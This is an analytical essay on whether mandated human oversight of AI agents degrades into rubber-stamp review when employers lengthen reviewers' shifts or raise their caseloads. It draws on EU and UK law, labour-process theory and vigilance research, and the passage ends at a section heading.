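# Can required human oversight of AI agents become a means to longer shifts and rubber-stamp review?

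## What does a human-oversight requirement ask for, and what does it leave to the employer?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor an automated system, check its output, and intervene in or override what it does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it similarly. The European Union and a number of countries have made oversight a legal duty for some uses of AI, and many companies have made it internal policy. An oversight requirement is any law, contract or policy under which a person must monitor, approve or be able to stop an automated system. Most such requirements specify that someone must be there, and often what that person must know. They usually leave the employer to decide how long the person works and how much there is to check. The question here is whether oversight still works when an employer can lengthen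 the shift or increase the amount to review.

### A reviewer's day

A recruitment agency might use an AI agent to handle job applications and employ a reviewer to approve what the agent does. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and acting on other systems, with little human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which a language model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. The agency's agent opens an application, checks dates and certificates, compares the candidate with the vacancy, and proposes to invite, reject or write back for a missing document. The software around the model then pauses at an approval checkpoint, where the reviewer sees the proposal with a few lines of reasoning and clicks to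 approve or refuse it. The reviewer repeats this for one proposal after another until the end of the shift.

This reviewer is a human in the loop, because the system cannot complete an action until a person approves it. The agency could instead have put a human on the loop, in which case the agent would send letters by itself while the reviewer watched and stepped in if something looked wrong. Or the reviewer could check all or a sample of last week's rejections, which would let the agency correct mistakes but not prevent them. The choice affects staffing, because an agent that needs approval for every action can work only as fast as its reviewer, while one person on the loop can nominally monitor as many agents as fit on the screen.

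Human reviewers have limits under any oversight arrangement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. This is an obvious worry for reviewers on the loop, who may go hours with nothing to do. In a position paper that draws on other people's findings, Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

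All of this can lead to rubber-stamp review, in which the reviewer approves proposals without examining them closely enough to find an error if there is one. Approval rates alone can't show whether this is happening, because a careful reviewer may approve 99 per cent of proposals if the agent is good, and someone who refuses one in ten may be doing so at random. It makes sense to check first whether the reviewer had enough time to examine the proposals.

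### Minutes per item

That is arithmetic:

**minutes per item = (working hours × 60 × share of time spent reviewing) ÷ number of items**

The formula is true by definition and gives an average. A rule that requires a reviewer to be present, or requires the reviewer to be qualified, sets none of the quantities on its right-hand side.

Suppose the agency's reviewer works eight hours a day, spends six of them on review and the rest on breaks, meetings and correspondence, and gets 120 applications. That leaves three minutes for each. Assume this is about how long it takes to open the CV, read the agent's reasons and compare the two. If the agency then lets the agent process 360 applications a day, the reviewer has one minute for each. The same person, with the same training, still approves every rejection, but can give at most a third of the applications the three-minute check. Either the others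 get no check, or all 360 get a skim. The reviewer would also have one minute per application if the agency kept the caseload at 120 but assigned other duties that left only two hours a day for review.

If the agency stretches the shift to twelve hours and assigns 180 applications, the reviewer still has three minutes for each, but the last sixty now reach someone in the ninth to twelfth hour of work. The identity doesn't account for fatigue. It limits how much care an application can get but doesn't guarantee that care. A rule on one quantity also leaves the employer free to change the others. An employer who must keep to three minutes per item can lengthen the day, and one who must keep to eight hours can raise the caseload.

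For a person on the loop, the "items" are machines or running tasks. Someone who watches ten agents can give each one an average of six minutes of attention an hour, if they do nothing else.

The identity does not give the number of minutes an item needs, and with AI agents there are reasons to think that number is large. Mitchell and colleagues list what an attentive overseer would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects, the inputs it passes to them, its plans, its exchanges with other components, and the content it finally produces. Agents generate all this faster than people can meaningfully review it. Reid and colleagues point out that software is something of an exception among the agents' tasks, because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, whereas in a field such as law a qualified practitioner has to verify it. Recruitment is closer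 to law, because no test will show at the time of the decision that a rejected candidate would have done the job well.

An "item" also has no fixed size. One click may approve a single letter, or a chain of forty steps that ends in a letter. As agents take on longer tasks, an employer can hold the number of approvals steady while the work behind each one grows. A caseload limit that counts clicks would not restrict that added work.

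### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and international standards detail its oversight provisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already enforce similar but less specific requirements. The Act's provisions cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. They divide the work between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it, in this case the recruitment agency.

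Article 14 mainly addresses providers. As of 27 July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires them to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Providers must supply the system to the deployer in a way that lets overseers remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

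In most cases, a person who watches the system and can intervene satisfies the article's wording. It doesn't require a human in the loop, so the employer may choose the arrangement that needs fewer people. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Law-enforcement, border and asylum authorities are exempt from this two-person rule where the law considers it disproportionate. This is the only place where the article specifies a number of people, and the number alone doesn't guarantee more review time per match. If two reviewers used to split 240 matches a day, each checked 120. Under the two-person rule, each must check all 240. Unless the employer hires more reviewers, each has half as much time per match, and the total human time spent on a match stays the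 same.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The July 2026 amendments left that sentence unchanged, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms from the consolidated text. The next paragraph of the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. Neither article contains a limit on hours, a maximum caseload or a staffing ratio. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but these logs don't record the reviewer's working day.

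A lawyer could still argue that these provisions require enough time for review. Oversight has to be effective, and a reviewer with twenty seconds for a file that needs three minutes arguably lacks "necessary support". The provider could also make the requirement more specific. Under Article 14 it may identify oversight measures for the deployer to implement, and under Article 26 the deployer must follow the instructions for use. If the recruitment agent's provider used those instructions to limit each reviewer to 120 approvals a day, the agency would have to comply, since its freedom to organise resources exists to carry out the provider's measures. But providers might decide against writing such instructions, because a caseload limit makes the product more expensive to use and a competitor may leave it out.

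In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise this division of labour, arguing that because the Act concentrates on providers, it does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The deployer controls the context, including the length of the queue, the hour of the day, and what happens to a reviewer who is slow. Making people aware of a bias is also a rather weak remedy if they have no time to act on that awareness.

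Evidence on how deployers apply Article 26 is thin and comes from practitioners. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff, reports that when companies have to document their human oversight, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough, though a chart shows only that a reviewer exists. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that governance frameworks offer some guidance on what overseers must be able to do, but little on whether they can realistically do it at each decision point. In the legislators' defence, any single figure would have been wrong for most of the systems the Act covers, which range from exam scoring to border control. But someone has to test compliance with open wording, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* argues that traditional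 methods cannot easily do so.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed high-risk areas, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain both oversight articles. The regulation also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and must now take measures to support that understanding.

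### Data-protection law and "meaningful" involvement

An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to the agency. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law since 2018, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

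Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if the agency puts a reviewer between the agent and the rejection letter, the decision may fall outside it. That gives a company a reason to want a human in the process apart from any errors the human might catch. European data-protection authorities warned companies against fabricating human involvement in their joint guidance of 2018. The involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and it has to come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. That last condition is about as close as the guidance comes to addressing the reviewer's time, since considering all the relevant data takes minutes, though nobody has specified how many.

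Courts have considered how much a human contributes to a decision, not just whether one is involved. In April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA itself counts as an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it when deciding on a loan. By the same reasoning, if a recruitment agency's reviewer almost always follows an AI agent's ranking of candidates, the ranking itself might count as the automated decision.

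These tests are better than a headcount because they depend on what the human did. In practice, though, they apply to one decision at a time, after it has been made, and usually only if the rejected person suspects that nobody read the file and is willing to go to court or complain to a regulator. No one in this process routinely inspects caseloads.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, rewrote Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new version permits more automated decisions than before, subject to safeguards. It also writes the test into the statute, so that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not mention time or caseload, but it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts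 as meaningful involvement, which could in principle include a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. The European Commission proposed amendments to the EU's GDPR in November 2025, and these were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to White & Case.

### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closest to a staffing rule, but it applies more narrowly, to companies such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms, whose software assigns jobs, sets pay and suspends accounts. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, according to European figures cited in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

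Article 10 of the directive, in the official text on EUR-Lex, requires platforms to ensure "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight of individual decisions that automated systems take or support. As in the AI Act, overseers must have competence, training and authority, including the authority to override. The directive goes further than the AI Act by requiring a human to take any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. It also protects overseers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions.

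The requirement for "sufficient human resources" bears on the number of items per person. An inspector could divide the number of automated decisions by the number of overseers and ask whether the result is compatible with effective oversight. The directive gives no figure to compare it with, though member states may adopt more favourable rules and could set one. The protection from reprisal may matter as much. If a reviewer misses a quota of forty account suspensions an hour because she reads the drivers' explanations, and the platform disciplines her, she could argue that it punished her for exercising her function. No court has yet decided whether working slowly enough to read is protected.

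The directive does set deadlines, but they add to the pressure on reviewers. Under Article 11, a worker can ask the platform to review a significant decision, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. This is a sensible protection for workers, who may have lost their income overnight. But the platform must meet the deadline however many requests arrive, so after a wave of suspensions, a platform that does not hire more reviewers can only keep up by making shifts longer or reviews shorter.

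Other protections in the directive are meant for platform workers, such as couriers and drivers, rather than the people who oversee the algorithm. Article 12 forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on platform workers. Article 17 requires platforms to disclose, on request, the average weekly hours of the people who regularly work through them, but there is no matching duty to disclose overseers' hours. An overseer would benefit from these articles only if she were a platform worker herself, which is possible because the definition of platform work includes online work.

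Breaches of the oversight and review articles can be fined up to the GDPR's upper limit of 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, a directive binds the member states, and generally creates duties for companies only through national law, which was due by 2 December 2026. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, cites a survey by the news site EUobserver which found that four of the 27 states met the deadline: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Around ten more had finished consultations or published work plans. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, adds that trade unions expect some of the others to weaken existing labour law when they write the directive into national law. Most platform overseers in the EU are therefore still waiting for a national law that requires sufficient human resources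 for oversight.

### Working-time law

That leaves the general law on working hours, which applies to the reviewer as to any other employee. In the EU, the 2003 Working Time Directive limits the working week to an average of 48 hours including overtime, normally calculated over a period of up to four months. It also entitles workers to eleven consecutive hours of rest in every 24 and an uninterrupted day off each week.

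The 48-hour weekly limit leaves the employer a good deal of room. The twelve-hour shift in the example above is lawful, and four of them make exactly 48 hours. Because the limit is an average, employers can schedule a run of 60-hour weeks if lighter weeks make up for it. Member states may also let individual workers agree to opt out of the limit. Workers who opt out keep their right to daily rest, but they can still work up to thirteen hours a day, less breaks, six days a week. The United Kingdom has kept much the same system.

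The only rule on the pace of work is a general principle in Article 13 of the Working Time Directive. An employer who organises work in a certain pattern must take account of the need to adapt the work to the worker, in particular to relieve monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate. Reviewing a queue of approval prompts is fairly described in those terms. But the article sets no numerical limit, and its purpose is to protect the reviewer's health, so it gives no claim to the job applicant whose case is under review.

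American federal law sets no general limit on how many hours employees aged 16 or over may work. The Fair Labor Standards Act requires employers to pay covered workers at least one and a half times their regular rate for hours beyond 40 in a week. Many salaried administrative and professional employees are exempt from this overtime rule, and one test for the administrative exemption is whether the employee exercises discretion and independent judgment on significant matters. Giving a reviewer more real authority to overrule the machine therefore strengthens the employer's argument that it owes her no overtime pay. The separate hours limits for truck drivers and airline pilots do not cover someone who approves an AI agent's actions at a desk.

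The table shows what each text fixes for the reviewer. "Power to stop" includes the power to override a single decision.

| Text | Presence | Competence | Hours | Caseload | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | For significant decisions, with exceptions | Only in guidance | No | No | Single decisions, in guidance |
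| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Mostly on request | No | No | No; ministers may define "meaningful" | No express power; the person affected may contest |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Yes | Yes | No | "Sufficient human resources", no figure | Yes, for decisions |
| EU Working Time Directive | No | No | 48-hour average with opt-out; 11 hours' daily rest | No | No |
| US Fair Labor Standards Act | No | No | No ceiling for adults; overtime pay for many | No | No |

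## Why might an employer respond with longer shifts or larger caseloads?

Most of these laws require a reviewer but let the employer set the caseload and much of the working day, so the outcome depends on what employers want from review. Labour-process theory, which studies how employers turn the hours they pay for into finished work, gives reasons to expect that they will try to get more approvals out of each reviewer. The theory is mainly Marxist in origin and most of its founding studies are about factories, so it needs some adapting to fit a person who approves what an AI agent proposes.

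### What an employer buys

The modern debate began with Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Its starting point is that an employment contract, unlike an order for steel, doesn't fix how much the employer will get. The employer buys only "the power to labor over an agreed period of time". To get more work for the wage, the employer can lengthen the working day or get more out of each hour (work intensification). For a reviewer, that means longer shifts or more items per hour.

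Managers find it hard to speed up workers who know the job better than they do. According to Braverman, employers solved this problem with the methods of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". In the 1880s, machinists decided for themselves how to cut metal. Taylor identified twelve variables in that decision, ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests over 26 years, and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination. Management then planned each job in advance, including the exact time allowed, and the machinist followed instructions. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution, and argues that managers later divided up office work in the same way.

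Although a reviewer seems to be in the opposite position, keeping the judgment while the machine executes, someone else decides what the approval screen shows, which buttons it has and how soon the next file appears. Braverman scorned workplace reforms that gave workers "the illusion of making decisions by choosing among fixed and limited alternatives", and the phrase fairly describes a choice between "approve" and "refuse" with one minute to read the file.

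### Output games, machine pacing and deskilling

Braverman deliberately left out how workers respond. The sociologist Michael Burawoy thought this a serious gap, and had taken a job as a machine operator in a South Chicago factory to study it. Heron (1982), in *The Anatomy of Work*, reviews the resulting book, *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The factory paid a bonus for output above a quota, and the operators made a game of reaching it, which they called "making out". According to a passage quoted in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026), some operators were content with 125 per cent of the quota, while others were in a foul mood if they made less than 140 per cent, the ceiling that everyone in the shop recognised. The operators worked hard without a foreman supervising them. When something slowed them down, they blamed the auxiliary workers rather than the management.

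Heron objects that Burawoy describes the game in detail but never proves that it makes workers accept the system, since people who need wages will turn up anyway. This damages Burawoy's larger theory of class consciousness, but his simpler observation that people with a target and a bonus will speed themselves up doesn't depend on that theory. The observation is the part that applies to a reviewer whose screen shows her daily count.

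*Contested Terrain* (1979), by the economist Richard Edwards, centres on the struggle over the pace of work. It distinguishes three kinds of control: direct supervision by a boss, "technical control" through machinery that sets the pace, and "bureaucratic control" through rules and job ladders. Software that opens the next file as soon as the reviewer closes the last one is technical control. Heron finds Edwards's history unconvincing, because textile mills had machine pacing well before 1900 and railways had bureaucratic rules in the 1850s, long before Edwards's dates. The categories are still usable even if his chronology is wrong.

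Critics have argued most over the claim that automation always deskills, leaving workers with ever simpler jobs. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman thought this too simple. Burawoy, in *Between Marxist Orthodoxy and Critical Theory*, still criticized him for assuming that employers want to remove skill, have the power to do so, and gain by it. Burawoy replied that removing skill sometimes caused problems that outweighed the benefits.

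British surveys suggest that a job can demand more education while giving the worker less say. Felstead, Gallie and colleagues, in *Skills at Work in Britain*, found that jobs requiring a degree had reached an all-time high by 2012, although they called the overall evidence for continued upskilling mixed. TrainingZone's *The Changing Face of Work Skills* reports that the share of employees with a great deal of influence over how they did their tasks fell from 57 per cent in 1992 to 43 per cent in 2001, and was still 43 per cent in 2006. An employer could similarly meet a competence requirement for reviewers by hiring graduates and giving them no control over the queue.

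### From a legal duty to a longer queue

The sequence below, inferred from the theory, describes how an oversight requirement might weaken in practice. The evidence for the separate steps comes from other kinds of work.

The requirement creates a labour cost. Suppose the recruitment agency's reviewer costs 240 euros for an eight-hour day and the agent costs ten cents per application. At 120 applications a day, review costs two euros per application, about 95 per cent of the total. A manager who wants to save money will look first at the cost of review. Raising the reviewer's caseload to 360 applications a day cuts it to 67 cents per application.

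The agent's output can also grow faster than the reviewing staff. The agency can triple the number of applications the agent handles by paying for more computing, but to keep three minutes of review for each, it must recruit and train two more reviewers. If it doesn't, the review queue triples. Review can therefore get worse without anyone deciding to weaken it, unless the agency decides to fund the extra staff.

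Review also looks easy from outside, because a manager sees someone clicking "approve" most of the day and can't easily tell careful reading from staring at a file. Employers have long treated time that looks idle as spare capacity. Braverman describes an Indiana bank that hired consultants to find other routine duties for tellers when the counter was quiet. The bank cut its staff from 123 to 104 and presented the change as making the work more interesting. Technology firms and trade bodies have had similar ideas about drivers of self-driving trucks. Karen Levy's draft chapter *RoboTruckers* quotes an American trucking association that expected drivers "unshackled from the wheel" to take on order processing, customer service and sales. Such extra duties reduce the share of time spent reviewing in the formula for minutes per item, even if the caseload stays the same.

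Finally, pay and targets may reward throughput. If the agency pays a bonus for each hundred decisions, the reviewer has her own reason to skim. A careless approval looks the same as a careful one on the day she gives it, whereas Burawoy's machine operators had to produce a usable part. Reviewers may then resent a colleague who lowers everyone's numbers by repeatedly sending files back for a second look.

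Survey evidence from before AI agents supports part of this. Green (2000) conjectured in *Why Has Work Effort Become More Intense* that some technologies raise the productivity of hard-working employees more than that of others, which gives employers a reason to demand effort. Green, Felstead and colleagues report in *Work Intensity in Britain* that 31 per cent of British workers in 2017 had jobs that required "very high speed" most or all of the time, four percentage points more than in 2012. In the statistical analysis in *Working Still Harder*, measures of technological change, reorganisation, the need to learn new things and other factors together account for 51 per cent of the increase in British work intensity from 2001 to 2017. This figure does not isolate the effect of technology.

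The effect of technology also varies from place to place. In *The intensification of work in Europe*, Green and McIntosh found higher effort in jobs that used computers more. But they found very little intensification in western Germany, Denmark and Greece, and the fastest rise in Britain. Effort grew faster where trade-union membership had declined most.

### Truckers and translators

Work in American long-distance trucking had already intensified before anyone proposed self-driving trucks. The sociologist Viscelli (2020) traces the change to 1980, when the government deregulated the industry. Before that, a single contract negotiated by the Teamsters union set pay and conditions at all the large employers, and the average trucker in the 1970s earned the equivalent of over $100,000 a year. By 2020, drivers at the companies most likely to automate earned about half that. Carriers paid them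 by the mile and usually not for waiting, so warehouse delays cost the driver rather than the company. The economist Michael Belzer called the trucks "sweatshops on wheels". Satellite tracking let managers direct drivers from a distance, and large firms could manage with recruits who had six months' experience.

Viscelli asks whether automation would repeat this. After talking with developers, company owners, drivers and union officials for three years, he described an "autopilot" scenario in which the truck drives itself on the highway and a person stays in the cab to drive on local roads and handle emergencies. He reports that large trucking companies favoured it. The driver and the machine together could work far longer shifts than a driver alone, and the company would not have to build depots for driverless trucks.

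Whether longer shifts pay depends on whether the law counts watching a machine as work. Federal hours-of-service rules, as Viscelli describes them, limit a trucker to 11 hours of driving and 14 hours on duty in a day. If the hours in which the truck drives itself count as duty, he expects autopilot to be too expensive for most companies. If they count as rest, a driver could spend weeks in the cab, sleeping when possible and getting up whenever the truck needs help. This is a forecast, and Viscelli has not observed such shifts. But under any limit on hours, an employer could lengthen shifts without breaking the limit if watching a machine did not count as work. The same question would arise for someone who sleeps next to a laptop in case an AI agent needs an approval at night.

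Levy's *RoboTruckers* describes closer monitoring of truckers. Companies sold caps that read a driver's brainwaves for signs of fatigue, and cameras that watched the driver's eyelids and sent video to the boss. Levy argues that partly automated vehicles still need a person to pay attention, and because people do this badly, firms monitor and nag them. An employer with tired reviewers might likewise buy monitoring software before shortening their shifts. Some people in trucking have suggested that fatigue detectors could eventually replace limits on drivers' hours.

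Translation agencies commonly pay less per word for correcting machine output, known as post-editing, than for a new translation. At 60 per cent of the full rate, a translator has to get through two-thirds more words to earn the same. The lower rate is fair if correcting a text takes 40 per cent less time than translating it. If the machine's version is poor, the translator has to work longer or leave errors in. According to Braverman, early manufacturers who bought work by the piece from subcontractors had a similar problem, because they knew what each unit would cost but not how good it would be.

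### Someone to take the blame

The reviewer costs the employer money, but she may also be useful as someone to blame when something goes wrong, even if she had no real chance of preventing it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which the nearest human took the blame for a system they only partly controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person in Elish's "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

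One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. Yet early newspaper headlines blamed human error. Her account of aircraft autopilots is closer to a reviewer's situation. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only component that can have failed. The supplier of an AI agent could shift blame in the same way by telling customers in the manual to have a person check every output. Any mistake that got through would then formally count as a mistake in checking.

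In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. As Elish recounts, federal investigators found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The driver had also been looking down. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

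Operators do not always take the blame for an accident. When the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard about it, months of inquiry had established the fault. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed straight after a well-publicised accident. They are also more likely to be blamed if they could in theory have seen the problem. An approval log puts reviewers in that position, because it records that a named person had the file on her screen and clicked to approve it.

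Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and does not claim that companies hire people as scapegoats. It is a further inference that they have a reason to, and that inference has limits. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence, so blaming a reviewer will not spare it from paying damages. But it can dismiss her, announce that it has dealt with the problem and keep the system running. If the law requires a human reviewer, she also serves as proof of compliance. She serves both purposes just by being there, so giving her more time would not help the employer with either.

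Cory Doctorow's *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025) calls someone in this position a "reverse centaur", meaning a person who assists a machine instead of being assisted by one. His example is a freelancer whose summer reading guide, published by Hearst, included books that a chatbot had made up. The freelancer had produced almost all of a 64-page supplement, while at another magazine, short lists of the same kind had taken three interns, an experienced editor and a fact-checking department. Doctorow argues that the freelancer's real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes, on a schedule that made it impossible to catch them. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether the freelancer's boss told him to use AI, so the workload may have been an employer's plan or the freelancer's own attempt to take on more work than he could do.

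### Reasons for an employer to protect review

Employers also have reasons to give reviewers more time, and automation can make that easier. *RoboTruckers* gives the example of the Associated Press, which used software to raise its output of quarterly earnings stories from 300 to 4,400 and said that this freed its journalists for more enterprising work. Viscelli describes a better future for truckers, in which driverless trucks cover the highway between depots and people drive the local stretches and work closer to home. He expects carriers to choose autopilot unless public policy makes this alternative worthwhile. In an interview with Paula Lacy, Doctorow says that when workers are in charge, they tend to use the time that automation saves to improve quality, while owners tend to use it to increase quantity. This contrast is too simple, since some owners make their money from quality.

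Errors cost employers money, and this is probably the best reason to doubt the prediction. By tripling the reviewer's caseload, the recruitment agency saves 1.33 euros per application. If the quicker check lets through one more mistake in every hundred applications, the agency loses money only if each of those mistakes costs more than 133 euros. Inviting an unqualified candidate might well cost that much, because the client will complain. Rejecting a good candidate probably costs the agency nothing, because she never learns why and the client hires someone else. The agency therefore has good reason to check invitations carefully and hardly any reason to check rejections, though candidates most need a human to check the rejections.

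Skilled reviewers can also leave. An employer who loses an experienced lawyer or radiologist over an unmanageable queue has to pay for a replacement, and may lose the judgment that made the review useful. The threat of leaving is weaker where software has made people easier to replace, as it did in trucking. A competence requirement strengthens the reviewer's position if someone enforces it, because the employer then can't replace her with an unqualified applicant.

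Unions can bargain over caseload as they have over the speed of machines. Burawoy argues that it matters whether unions are established before the technology arrives. British workers were already organised when employers mechanised, and they kept more control over the work than American workers, whose large unions came after the machines. Green and McIntosh found a correlation across countries between union decline and harder work, though this cannot show that weaker unions caused the harder work. The operators in Burawoy's factory might have kept something like their 140 per cent ceiling even without a union, since it was an informal limit. Reviewers who work alone from home would find it harder to agree on such a limit.

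### When to expect which

The two predictions fit different employers. Caseloads will probably grow where mistakes harm outsiders, take months to surface and are hard to trace to a hurried approval, and where the employer competes on price and can easily replace its reviewers. Recruitment meets most of these conditions. But when a bank uses an AI agent to change its payment software, a bad change can cost the bank money the same afternoon, and few people are qualified to spot one in advance. Such an employer should want careful review even if no law requires it. An oversight requirement is therefore most likely to turn into rubber-stamp review where the people it protects have the least influence over the employer.

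An employer who pays by the hour saves little by lengthening shifts. Two reviewers on twelve-hour shifts cost about as much in wages as three on eight-hour shifts. In the United States, a reviewer with overtime rights who works five twelve-hour days in a week earns 70 hours' pay for 60 hours' work, about 17 per cent more per hour. Such an employer would probably prefer to raise the caseload. Longer shifts make more sense if reviewers have a fixed salary and no right to overtime pay, if the agents run all night and two shifts can replace three, or if qualified reviewers are scarce or expensive to train. A law that requires well-qualified reviewers but does not limit their hours can add to that scarcity, and so give the employer a reason to lengthen their shifts.

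## How much worse does checking get with long hours and heavy caseloads?

Longer shifts and larger caseloads may harm checking in different ways, but discussions of "fatigue" tend to treat three causes of bad checking as one. The first is time on task, or how long a person has been checking since the last break. The second is hours on shift, which matter separately because a reviewer who got up at five in the morning and is in her eleventh hour of work may be tired even straight after a break. The third is the number of items per hour, which limits the attention each item can get, since even a rested reviewer may have only one minute per file. Most of the experiments involve people who watch screens, read medical images or treat patients.

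### Time on task

During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and fewer aircraft after about 45. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, published in 1948, observers spent two hours watching a hand move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

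Hundreds of experiments on the vigilance decrement followed, and regulators acted on them. British guidance on cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and EU aviation rules limit airport staff to about 20 minutes of looking at baggage images at a stretch. Yet *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that only four of the 608 earlier studies on the subject in the medical database Medline were of people doing their real work. One was the brief wartime report on radar. Another mixed simulated aircraft into live air traffic for 16 radar operators and found no decrement.

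### Rare errors and reliable machines

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in laboratory search experiments in 2005. In Wolfe's later model, rarity makes searchers give up on each image sooner and require stronger evidence before they report a target. In an undercover test of American airport security, screeners missed over 70 per cent of mock knives, guns and explosives. Rarity may be part of the reason, though the test did not isolate its effect.

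Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell good items from bad ones from her willingness to raise an alarm. It measures ability as

**d′ = z(share of bad items flagged) − z(share of good items flagged)**

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose the recruitment agency's reviewer gets 1,000 of the AI agent's proposals, ten of which are wrong. If she flags 84 per cent of the wrong ones and 16 per cent of the right ones, her d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. If she then becomes more reluctant to object, she might flag 50 per cent of the wrong ones and just over 2 per cent of the right ones. Her d′ is 0 − (−2), which is still 2. She now catches five mistakes instead of eight, although her ability has not changed. She also makes far fewer false objections, so the number of proposals she judges correctly rises from about 840 to about 970. When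 errors are rare, a reviewer's overall accuracy can improve while she misses more of them.

A better AI agent makes fewer errors, so its reviewer may become less likely to notice them. This need not leave candidates worse off. If the agent's error rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the share of all decisions that are wrong and get through still drops slightly, from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. But most of the protection now comes from the agent's accuracy, and the reviewer adds much less than her employer may assume.

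Consistently reliable automation also seems to make people worse at catching its failures, at least when they have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit while also watching for malfunctions that an automated system missed. The volunteers were much worse at catching these when the automation had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied, an effect the researchers called "complacency". When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. This suggests that reviewers may miss more errors if employers fill their quiet moments with other duties, such as the customer calls that a trucking association wanted drivers of self-driving trucks to take.

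### A million mammograms

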